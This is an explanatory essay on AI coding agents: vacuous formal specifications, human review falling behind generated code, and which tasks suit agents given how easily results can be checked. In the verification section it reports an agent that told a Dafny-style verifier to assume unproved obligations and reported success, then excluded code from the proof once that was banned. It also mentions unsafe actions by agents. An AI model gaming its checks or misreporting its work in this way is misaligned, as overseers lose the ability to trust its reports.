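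Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Verified but Vacuous*. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. Always returning 0 meets that specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also found that a high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. In their reproduction of an earlier system, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. For these programs, Dafny had established basic properties, such as that they would finish running, but not that their results were right. In the researchers' own system, every accepted program had to refer to a written specification, yet 11.5% of the accepted programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Incomplete specifications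 are a likely cause, though some of the failures may have had other causes.

Philipp describes a mistake of this kind in software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because the specification didn't include the order of the fields. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people, the connection appeared to work until the first encrypted message, which failed.

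No proof about results can show that a program takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so Philipp checked this separately with measuring tools. (An attacker can sometimes work out a key from small differences in timing.)

The agent also tried to get around the verifier. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early version, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban exclusions automatically because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, legitimately lies outside the proof. Someone therefore has to read the list of assumptions and exclusions as well as the specification.

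### Stating what is wanted

Optimists expect automated checking to remove the bottleneck soon. Bursuc and colleagues imagine that the tools that prepare programs to run will also verify them as a routine last step, and that people may eventually write only specifications. The results on VeriContest make this more plausible than it was a year ago. V in the earlier calculation would then be the time needed to read the specification and check whatever it leaves out, rather than the time needed to read or test the code.

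That trade-off suits some software very well. Anyone can understand the three rules for `split` in a minute, however complicated the code that satisfies them. Encryption standards already say in great detail what a program must compute. Philipp's supervisor only directed the agents and reviewed their work, writing no code or proofs.

*The Specification Spectrum* replies that the hard work moves to the specification. It argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Programmers who write code by hand also work out what it should do as they go, while someone who writes only the specification has to do all of that thinking in advance. A verified core also has to exchange data with unverified databases, libraries and other programs.

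Philipp's project partly supports both sides. Agents proved that several encryption building blocks compute exactly the right results. For the larger network programs, the proofs mostly showed only that the programs wouldn't crash in certain ways, and tests against other people's software had to cover the rest. For the messaging program's windows and buttons, somebody had to look at the screen and decide whether they were acceptable.

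Models can help write specifications too, but a person then has to check them. On VeriContest, the best model got 57.2% of them right in May, and newer models may do better. One safeguard is to have a model write the specification twice and use a solver to check whether the two versions mean the same thing. Here too, the model can make the same mistake both times. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that when both versions were wrong, they agreed 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. Writing the versions in two different formal languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%.

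Serbanuta and colleagues started from specifications that experts had already reviewed. They don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. Two drafts of that specification could agree and still be incomplete, because they may both omit a rule that nobody has mentioned. In the billing program, for example, someone at the company has to decide that bank account numbers must stay out of the log before any agent can prove that they do.

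## When a team produces more code than it can review

A programmer working alone will usually stop asking for new drafts when they have more than they can check. On a team, one person generates a change and another reviews it, so changes can easily arrive faster than the reviewer can check them.

Suppose five programmers work a combined 200 hours a week. A change takes four hours to write by hand and one hour to review, so they finish 40 changes a week, with 160 hours of writing and 40 of reviewing. Then they start using agents, and writing a change takes one hour of a programmer's time. If they divide the week as before, they write 160 changes and review 40, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 120 a week.

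If the team moves hours from writing to reviewing, it can finish 100 changes a week, but its programmers then spend half their time reading each other's code instead of a fifth. Even if the agents took no human time and the team spent all its hours on review, the limit would be 200 changes a week. The team can also read less carefully, leave some changes unread, or generate fewer changes.

### From commits to releases

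Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code ends up in released software. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool and when. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with current developers with no recorded AI use would have been unreliable, because many of them may use AI privately.

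These are the estimated effects of using autocomplete, interactive agents and unattended agents together:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and a tool adopted at the start of a busy month looks more effective than it is. To limit this, the researchers picked comparison developers who were also active on the matching date and had been similarly active in the 12 weeks before it. As a check, they also applied the method to coding tools without AI.

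Review can't account for the whole drop in the table. Lines of code rose 17-fold while commits rose less than threefold, and that difference appears before anyone reviews the code. Some of it may only mean that models write more lines for the same job. Review happens between the pull request and the release, where the increase falls from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold. Even there, a count of releases can understate progress, because a team that releases monthly will still have twelve releases a year if each one contains twice as much.

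### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer minimizing costs changes the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production, which AI can increase, and the human effort needed at the next. Extra code is thus a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. A simple formula with this elasticity is

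Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and Y is the output. The exponent −3 gives the right elasticity because in formulas of this type it equals 1/(1 + 3). The two equal weights of 0.5 are only for illustration and don't come from the paper.

| Code (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

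Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but ten times the code raises it by only 26%. When X is 10, the code's part of the sum is only 0.0005, while the human part is still 0.5. More code can hardly reduce the sum further, so output can't rise above 1.26 times its original level without more human effort. With this much code, doubling human effort nearly doubles output. If the elasticity were 1, there would be no ceiling, and with equal weights ten times the code would give 3.16 times the output.

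A large increase in code can become a small increase in releases because losses accumulate when one stage feeds another. If the output of 1.26 goes into a second stage with the same formula and unchanged human effort, that stage's output is 1.10.

The estimate of 0.25 summarizes the pattern in the data, so it isn't separate evidence of what holds teams back. The H in the formula could be code review, but it could just as well be deciding what to build. It also needn't stay fixed, since Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to ease some of the later bottlenecks too.

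### One company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

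The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it kept growing over months of use.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The gain was also concentrated in newer code, at 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

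The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers did produce more code, although we can't tell from the study how much that code was worth. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

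The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, and the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

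Applied to the growing volume, these percentages give approximately the following numbers for every 100 pull requests the company had before:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

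The company's quality figures barely moved. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

### Hundreds of companies with slower reviews

The company in that study had unusually generous tool budgets and an ambitious target, so its results may not be typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compared early adopters of coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the time a firm takes to get security and legal approval has little to do with how fast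 it is growing.

The paper's results have changed with newer data. The August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. Adopting agents raised pull requests by 23% but had no significant effect on the number of finished tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to assign and track work. The data ruled out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks.

The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. Chris Woodruff, who writes about keeping software simple, summarizes it in his newsletter *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Pull requests rose by 35.7% and finished tasks by 13.7%, though the rise in finished tasks is only borderline significant. This is some evidence that agents increase the amount of finished work, by slightly more than the largest increase the August version allowed for. The firms may have learned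 to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved.

The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself lengthened by similar proportions. Reviewers and authors also exchanged 38.6% more comments per change. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

### Did review become more thorough or thinner?

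Woodruff argued that most overloaded teams approve code without properly reviewing it. The next day he read the November version. He then withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder".

The figures he reports don't fully support that conclusion. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4%, while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%. If the two estimates are comparable, each pull request got only about 6% more review time, so most of the 56% delay must be waiting, either for the reviewer to start or for the author to respond.

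The additional comments are better evidence of careful reading, but worse code from agents could also explain them. Reviewers would then comment more even if they read no more carefully than before. The August version found that a larger share of changes needed revision, and *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on it, says that requests for revisions nearly doubled. This suggests that worse code explains at least part of the increase in comments.

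Review at He's company clearly became less thorough. The share of changes that people commented on, out of those they reviewed, fell from about 44% to 31%. If the company had just been sending its simple changes to the automated reviewer and leaving the difficult ones to people, that share should have risen.

Both studies find that AI-written code takes longer to review. At He's company, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more comments. They were no less likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected AI-written and other changes alike. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label.

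The two studies may disagree because reviewers were under different amounts of pressure. A firm with a third more pull requests can move some people's time from writing to reviewing, as Chen and Stratton's firms did. A firm with three times as many can't easily do that, especially if its target is based on the number of merged changes, regardless of how they were reviewed. Evidence from a single company isn't enough to confirm this explanation. An average over 655 firms can also hide some where review has become a formality.

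In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June. As these projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line, which suggests that review became less thorough. The comment rate was far lower for accounts that submit the work of many automated agents.

A falling rate per line is hard to interpret, because a model that writes twice as many lines for the same job will halve the rate even if reviewers behave as before. In Chen and Stratton's firms, however, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, and comments per line must have risen by around 30%. The choice of measure therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between the two samples. One reason may be that open-source projects often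 depend on a few maintainers who can't shift colleagues from writing to reviewing.

### What reverts and bug reports leave out

Neither He's study nor Chen and Stratton's found a clear decline in quality. That rules out an obvious disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary mistakes did not increase.

A team reverts a change when it soon notices a problem and undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Agents make fixing easier, so teams might revert less often even if they merged more faulty code. The revert rate at He's company is also a share of all pull requests, whereas customers notice the number of failures. The share fell even though reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, because pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

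The same company's developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes. In a separate analysis with OpenAI, Jellyfish found that 9.5% of pull requests were bug fixes at the companies that used AI most, compared with a baseline of 7.5%. Reverts did not rise comparably. The additional fixes may mean that AI causes more bugs, or that teams finally have time to fix old ones. Determining which would require tracing each bug back to the change that introduced it, which neither analysis did.

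Bug reports also have gaps, because someone has to run into a bug, recognize it and report it. A feature that nobody uses produces no reports. A count also gives a misspelled label the same weight as a failure that stops every payment. Woodruff points out that Chen and Stratton have no data on outages. An engineer at one firm told them about outages caused by AI-written changes, and said the firm then required a senior colleague to approve all generated code. This is one account from 21 interviews, but a count of bug reports could easily miss such a problem.

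The log line in `charge` would not show up in any of these measures, because the debits are correct and customers never see the log. Someone might discover the leak in a security audit a year later, long after the period either study could cover.

A team can get a better estimate by choosing 50 changes at random from those that people approved without comment or didn't review at all, and having someone who knows the code review them thoroughly. If that person finds serious faults in five, roughly one in ten such changes has a serious fault, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. This takes perhaps a week of one person's time and doesn't depend on customers noticing the faults.

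### Other things that may hold a team back

Many people in the industry consider review the main bottleneck. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how a team in the office of Google Cloud's chief technology officer found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents, just under half, named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software in the LeadDev survey, which a seller of AI review sponsored.

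Slow approval doesn't prove that review limits output. Suppose a feature takes 20 working days from the first request to release, two of them in review. If review takes 56% longer, the feature arrives about one day later. That delay can't explain why a team with far more code finishes hardly any more features. Review limits output only if reviewers have no time for additional changes, or if programmers submit fewer changes because they expect a long wait.

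Jellyfish suggests several other explanations in its comments on an early version of Chen and Stratton's study. For many teams, the limit on delivery may be requirements, design decisions, testing or coordination with other teams, rather than coding speed. Some firms use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance, which doesn't produce new features. Others spend the time saved on better tests or repairing old code, which is useful but doesn't show up in a count of finished tasks.

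Measuring output by finished Jira tasks may hide a limit of this kind, because a team can't finish more tasks than people decide to enter. If product managers request 50 features a quarter and the team already builds all 50, faster coding won't raise the count, however quickly colleagues review the code.

Product decisions and review also affect each other. Harjot Gill, who runs the review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. "That gate is gone," he said. Reviewers then get changes that perhaps nobody should have requested. Gill benefits if companies see review as the last line of defense, but his explanation makes sense, because when a prototype took three weeks, someone first asked whether it was worth the time.

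Some software passes review and is released but finds no users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new programs has grown since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, most sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and more of them fail to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps aren't very good, or people need time to discover them. Faster review wouldn't help with either problem. The study doesn't cover internal software, such as a billing program for a company's own staff, which has users from the first day.

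How much a firm should spend on faster review depends on which of these limits it faces. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review keeps its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Review is the bottleneck in that model, so a firm short of good ideas or customers would gain much less.

### How teams keep up

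The easiest remedy is to submit smaller changes. Woodruff recommends capping their size. At He's company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that agents make changes larger. But splitting a change can add review time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to get oriented in any change and one more minute for every ten lines, a 60-line change takes 16 minutes, but three 20-line changes take 36. So it makes sense to split a change by purpose, not just to make it shorter.

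Authors can also check generated code before submitting it for review. This helps even when it takes more time in total, because reviewers' time is scarcer. Suppose a review takes an hour, reviewers have 40 hours a week, and half of the drafts fail and need replacing. Each merged change then takes two reviews on average, so the team merges 20 a week. If authors spend 20 minutes checking each draft and catch 60% of the faulty ones before submitting them, each merged change takes only 1.4 reviews, and the team merges about 29 a week. The authors' checks take 40 minutes per merged change and save reviewers 36, so the team spends 4 more minutes on each change but merges over 40% more of them.

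Programmers who submit AI-generated code should include a short note listing what they ran, what they read and what they left unchecked. If nobody has tested a refund, for example, the reviewer can start there.

Review time should go where a mistake would do the most harm. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, to set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and to track the code that people no longer read. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their company had clear standards for reviewing generated code and applied them consistently.

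A programmer at Three Dots Labs, which teaches software development, often doesn't review generated code for the presentation layer, the part of a program that users see. Mistakes there are usually visible and easy to fix. In the billing program, the team could accept changes to an invoice's layout after automatic checks alone. Riskier parts should be reviewed by someone who knows the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews, so a company can't double its review capacity just by hiring, because new people first have to learn the system.

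Agents can help sort the queue. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex go through batches of incoming pull requests on his open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. A Place for Mom, an American company, hands over more of the work. Its Grace platform sends changes through a ten-stage review by several agents. Over ten months, its developers opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 (81%) of them, according to AAIF. So the process turns some changes away, but these figures don't show how many of the merged ones were faulty.

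Brian Yang's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT's advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that the team relied on several layers of tests, sandboxes that limit what an agent can damage, and reviewing pull requests in batches. Yang also described sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other teams to adopt the method gradually.

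Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents have made human review unnecessary. But separately generated programs often failed on the same inputs in a study he co-wrote, and the best AI reviewers found only about a third of known bugs. A team that drops human review for most of its code should at least have people review a sample of what it merges.

Sampling can test people's knowledge as well as the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at AI companies pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. An ordinary team could do this on a smaller scale by choosing one merged change a week and asking its author to explain it to a colleague. Half an hour is enough to find out whether anyone could fix it in an emergency.

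Woodruff notes that a team can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by approving them without understanding them, and a chart of approval times doesn't show which happened. Managers who set a target for approval time therefore need a second measure, such as the number of serious faults in a random sample of changes.

If reviewers still can't keep up, the team has to limit incoming changes. Some open-source projects automatically close pull requests from people their maintainers don't yet trust. A company can cap the number of changes waiting for review. With 80 in the queue and 40 reviews a week, a new change waits about two weeks, and by then other people may have altered the code around it. With a cap of 20, it waits about half a week, and the team still merges just as many changes each week. Anyone who wants to submit a change while the queue is full has to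 review a colleague's first.

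## Choosing work that suits these tools

When the review queue is full, a team has to decide which changes are worth generating at all. A programmer working alone faces the same decision, because every draft takes time to check. Four questions settle most cases:

1. How cheaply can someone check the result?
2. What would an escaped error cost?
3. Could anyone undo the damage?
4. Can the person who will do the checking judge the result?

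The longer a check takes compared with writing the code, the more often the model has to be right for the programmer to break even. The more damage an error does if it escapes the check, the more reliable the check must be. Suppose an agent saves 50 minutes on each accepted change. If an escaped error takes ten minutes to put right, the agent saves time even if every change contains one, but if an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours, the agent saves time only if it adds fewer than one per 1,200 changes.

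Undoing an error limits the harm if somebody notices it in time. Reverting a commit restores the old code, but it doesn't recover money the program has paid out or hide an account number that strangers have seen. An easy check also only helps someone who can tell a right result from a wrong one. Anyone can add up the shares that `split` returns, but few people know which employees may see which bills, so few can check whether the code shows bills to the right people.

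### Five tasks

| Task | Checking | Escaped error | Undoing it | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway chart | A look, and one value worked out by hand | Cheap | Draw it again | Anyone who knows the data |
| Boilerplate with existing tests | Seconds to run the tests, minutes to read | Usually cheap | Revert the commit | Any programmer on the project |
| Migration with known reference output | An automatic comparison | Possibly expensive | Switch back, while the old version still runs | Mostly the comparison itself |
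| Business logic in an old system | Hours, with rules that nobody wrote down | Often expensive, and it may add up unnoticed | The code, but not the bills already sent | The few people who know the rules |
| Access-control change | Hard, because nobody may get in who shouldn't | Very expensive | Impossible once someone has seen the data | Someone who knows security and the company |

A throwaway chart might show each department's electricity use over the past year. Its author can check it by adding up one bar by hand and seeing whether all twelve months are there. It is no longer a throwaway if the company uses it to decide which department has to cut costs.

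Boilerplate is routine code that nearly every project needs, such as code that copies form fields into a database. Tests that existed before an AI coding agent started work are independent of its mistakes.

Suppose the company moves its billing program to another programming language. It can run both versions on five years of old bills and compare every share to the cent, which will expose most errors even in a very large change. But the comparison only covers what happened in those five years, so if nobody received a refund, it doesn't test refunds. The new program also has to reproduce the old one's mistakes to pass.

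Business logic is the part of a program that applies a company's own rules. In an old billing system, for example, a line may exempt one tenant from heating costs because of a clause in a 1998 lease. If an agent mistakes the line for a leftover and removes it, the code still runs, may well pass the tests and is easier to read, so only someone who knows about the lease would notice the error.

A programmer learns very little from trying out an access-control change, which alters who may see or do what. If department heads should see only their own department's bills, a quick trial will confirm that they can see those, but it can miss that they also see everyone else's. With 6 roles and 15 kinds of record, a test can and should cover all 90 combinations. Even then, an attacker might guess bill numbers or send requests in an unusual order, so the check has to rule out whatever a hostile person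 could try. Attacks have also succeeded against much of the working code written by agents, which is a further reason for caution.

Preparation can change these answers. For the old billing system, an agent could first write tests that record the program's current output for a few thousand past bills, and list every rule it finds in the code. Someone from accounting can then go through the list and explain the exceptions. After that, checking changes to the business logic is much more like checking the migration.

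### What developers said in 2025

Developers' own judgments mostly fit this pattern. In their survey of 99 experienced users, Huang and colleagues counted how many answers mentioned a kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents:

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Boilerplate | 25 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
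| Prototypes and small projects | 12 | 0 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

These figures count mentions in answers to open questions, not success rates. A developer who never uses an agent on security-critical code can't say from experience how well it would do. The respondents also liked AI more than most programmers do, so their refusals to use it are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

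The table has no row for migrations, but one developer the researchers watched had moved a project to React, a popular library for building web pages. He said it took three days with agents and would probably have taken him two weeks by hand, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect it went well because React is common and the old code served as a guide. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests why "existing code" is too broad a category. Having to fit changes into an old program makes an agent's work harder, but the program is a great help if the agent only has to reproduce what it does.

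The developers in the study used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The study's conclusion about complex tasks is the most outdated. The best model now produces a mergeable change about half the time on the demanding tasks in FrontierCode 2.0. If a programmer can check such a change in a quarter of the time it would take to write, it makes sense to let the agent try.

The verdict on business logic is less outdated, since no model can infer a lease that isn't in the code. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the gain from AI was large in new repositories and statistically insignificant in old ones. The reasons for refusing to use AI for high-stakes work still hold almost entirely, because a better model makes errors rarer but doesn't reduce the harm from a leaked account number.

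Newer tools have also changed which tasks people attempt. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgment. That is hardest in work they couldn't have done themselves. As models improve, the fourth question may therefore be the deciding one more often.

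### Easier to check than to do

The advice to choose tasks whose results are easy to check is almost as old as ChatGPT. In December 2022, days after its release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* that the model produced convincing text without regard for truth, but was still useful where the user could easily check the answer. Their example was debugging, because a bug is generally easy to confirm once someone points it out. They were less sure about generating code, because a user could verify it in theory, but it was unclear whether this would be faster than writing the code by hand. The answer to that break-even question still depends on the task.

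*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) states the general principle that an unreliable solution is acceptable if it is far easier to verify than to generate. Encryption depends on the same imbalance, since finding the secret solution is practically impossible but recognizing it takes a split second.

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, gives the fullest account. It arranges tasks by how the effort of checking them compares with the effort of doing them. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims are far easier to make than to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

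Wei puts some data-processing programs in the middle group, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing one's own. But he also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. The tests for `split` served this purpose, as does the reference output in a migration.

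One of his examples is too optimistic. He writes that engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether strangers can read private messages. The `charge` function, which wrote bank account numbers to a log, would also have passed a layperson's inspection.

### Do models improve fastest where a machine can keep score?

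Wei draws a further conclusion, which he calls verifier's law. The easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- a computer can check many at once
- the score closely follows the real quality
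- the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, made much the same argument in a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). Karpathy says a model can practice a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. Programming fits well because a training system can reset a project and rerun its tests as often as the budget allows. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy called training on automatically verifiable rewards the major new stage in how companies build language models. According to the copy of his November post on MarketNews, tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense lag behind. Working on the business logic in an old system is one such task.

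If this is right, programmers benefit in two ways from work that can be checked quickly and automatically. Their checking time V is short, and the model's success rate p is high because the model has been trained on similar work. The rapid progress on formal proofs, where a proof checker scores each attempt, fits the claim well.

The evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says it is hard for benchmarks without a quick, reliable score to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few of the tasks that would test his rule.

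Karpathy's best-known comparison has a similar weakness. He contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles easy questions, with OpenAI's Codex, which can restructure a whole codebase in an hour. As Willison notes, voice mode runs on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the comparison is partly between an old model and a new one. In a later interview, summarized by MarketNews, Karpathy added that performance also depends on how much attention companies give a task in training. Models may still do badly on a task that is easy to score if no company has trained them on it.

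A high automatic score also reflects only what the score measures. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Keles points out in a blog post that a machine checks only the facts somebody chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader's comment on it predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than tasks that are hard to verify for other reasons. For example, running two billing systems side by side for a year is expensive but gives a clear answer, whereas people can judge in a second whether an invoice looks trustworthy and may still disagree.

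Finally, a score that a company used in training doesn't help a user who has no tests. In an example from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have detected. Likewise, a model might be very good at access control in general, but the person who asked for a change can't tell whether that change is right.

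### People who can't read the code

Many people who build software with AI can't read the code it writes. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code. A third were professional developers, a third were novices, and a third had no programming background. The three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes, was often flawed, and could look right while hiding deeper problems.

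When something broke, non-developers relied more than professionals on asking the model to try again instead of finding the fault. They were also more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

These differences were fairly small and based on people's descriptions of their own habits. A quarter of the participants whose answers the researchers could compare had placed themselves in a different group four weeks earlier. Still, it makes sense that people who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked generated code more often. Once the analysis accounted for such habits, the group labels no longer predicted how people checked.

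*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review of blogs and forums by the same team, described skipped testing, uncritical trust and checking delegated to the AI. The review covered 101 sources that people had chosen to write, so its percentages don't measure how common a habit is, although Roy cites it as showing that 36% of practitioners skip quality checks entirely. The survey gives a more believable picture, though not a very reassuring one. The typical answer in all three groups was to disagree that they skip checks, and to agree that they run the code to see if it works and ask the AI to check it.

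*FlowCheck* (2026) suggests what such users are likely to encounter. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial vibe-coding service, each build four small applications, including a shop with promotional codes. Each application went through four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganization and a change to an existing feature. After every stage, the researchers checked the result against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system. A user who tries only the newest feature would miss a failure in an older one. But users don't need to know how to program to write down what the application should do and go through the list after every change.

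Beginners can do more if somebody gives them a reliable test. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the work of 917 students in an introductory C course. The students described a task to a chatbot, and a website ran the resulting code against hidden tests. If the code was wrong, the student saw it with the failed test. If it was right, the system usually added a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice, before showing it to the student.

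When the first faulty program a student received contained a planted bug, 68% edited the code themselves, and 90% of all responses succeeded at the next step. When the model had made the error itself, 45% edited the code and 51% of responses succeeded. The comparison isn't a fair test of difficulty, because the planted bugs had been added to correct programs, and the typical repair took four characters. But the result shows that beginners can fix a small fault once they know it exists. Here, tests prepared by teachers revealed the fault, and finding it is the part beginners find hardest. Outside a classroom, a novice has to notice without such tests that, for example, a count of negative numbers is twice what it should be.

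### The case for letting them build

Without these tools, a programmer would spend some time W writing the code. Most people who can't program would use a spreadsheet, a paper list or nothing, so even a slow process of prompting and trying can be worthwhile for them. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed much more strongly than professionals that vibe coding lets them build things they otherwise couldn't.

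*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one of them. A woman who doesn't program built *SchoolTrips*, an app to help her and her colleagues manage school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the app and had the tool correct its bugs. The paper says this proves that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, but one success shows only that it's possible.

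She also knew how school trips work, which many professional programmers don't. If the app assigned 60 children to a bus with 50 seats, she would notice. People who build a tool for their own use can often answer the fourth question better than a hired developer, as long as the errors are visible.

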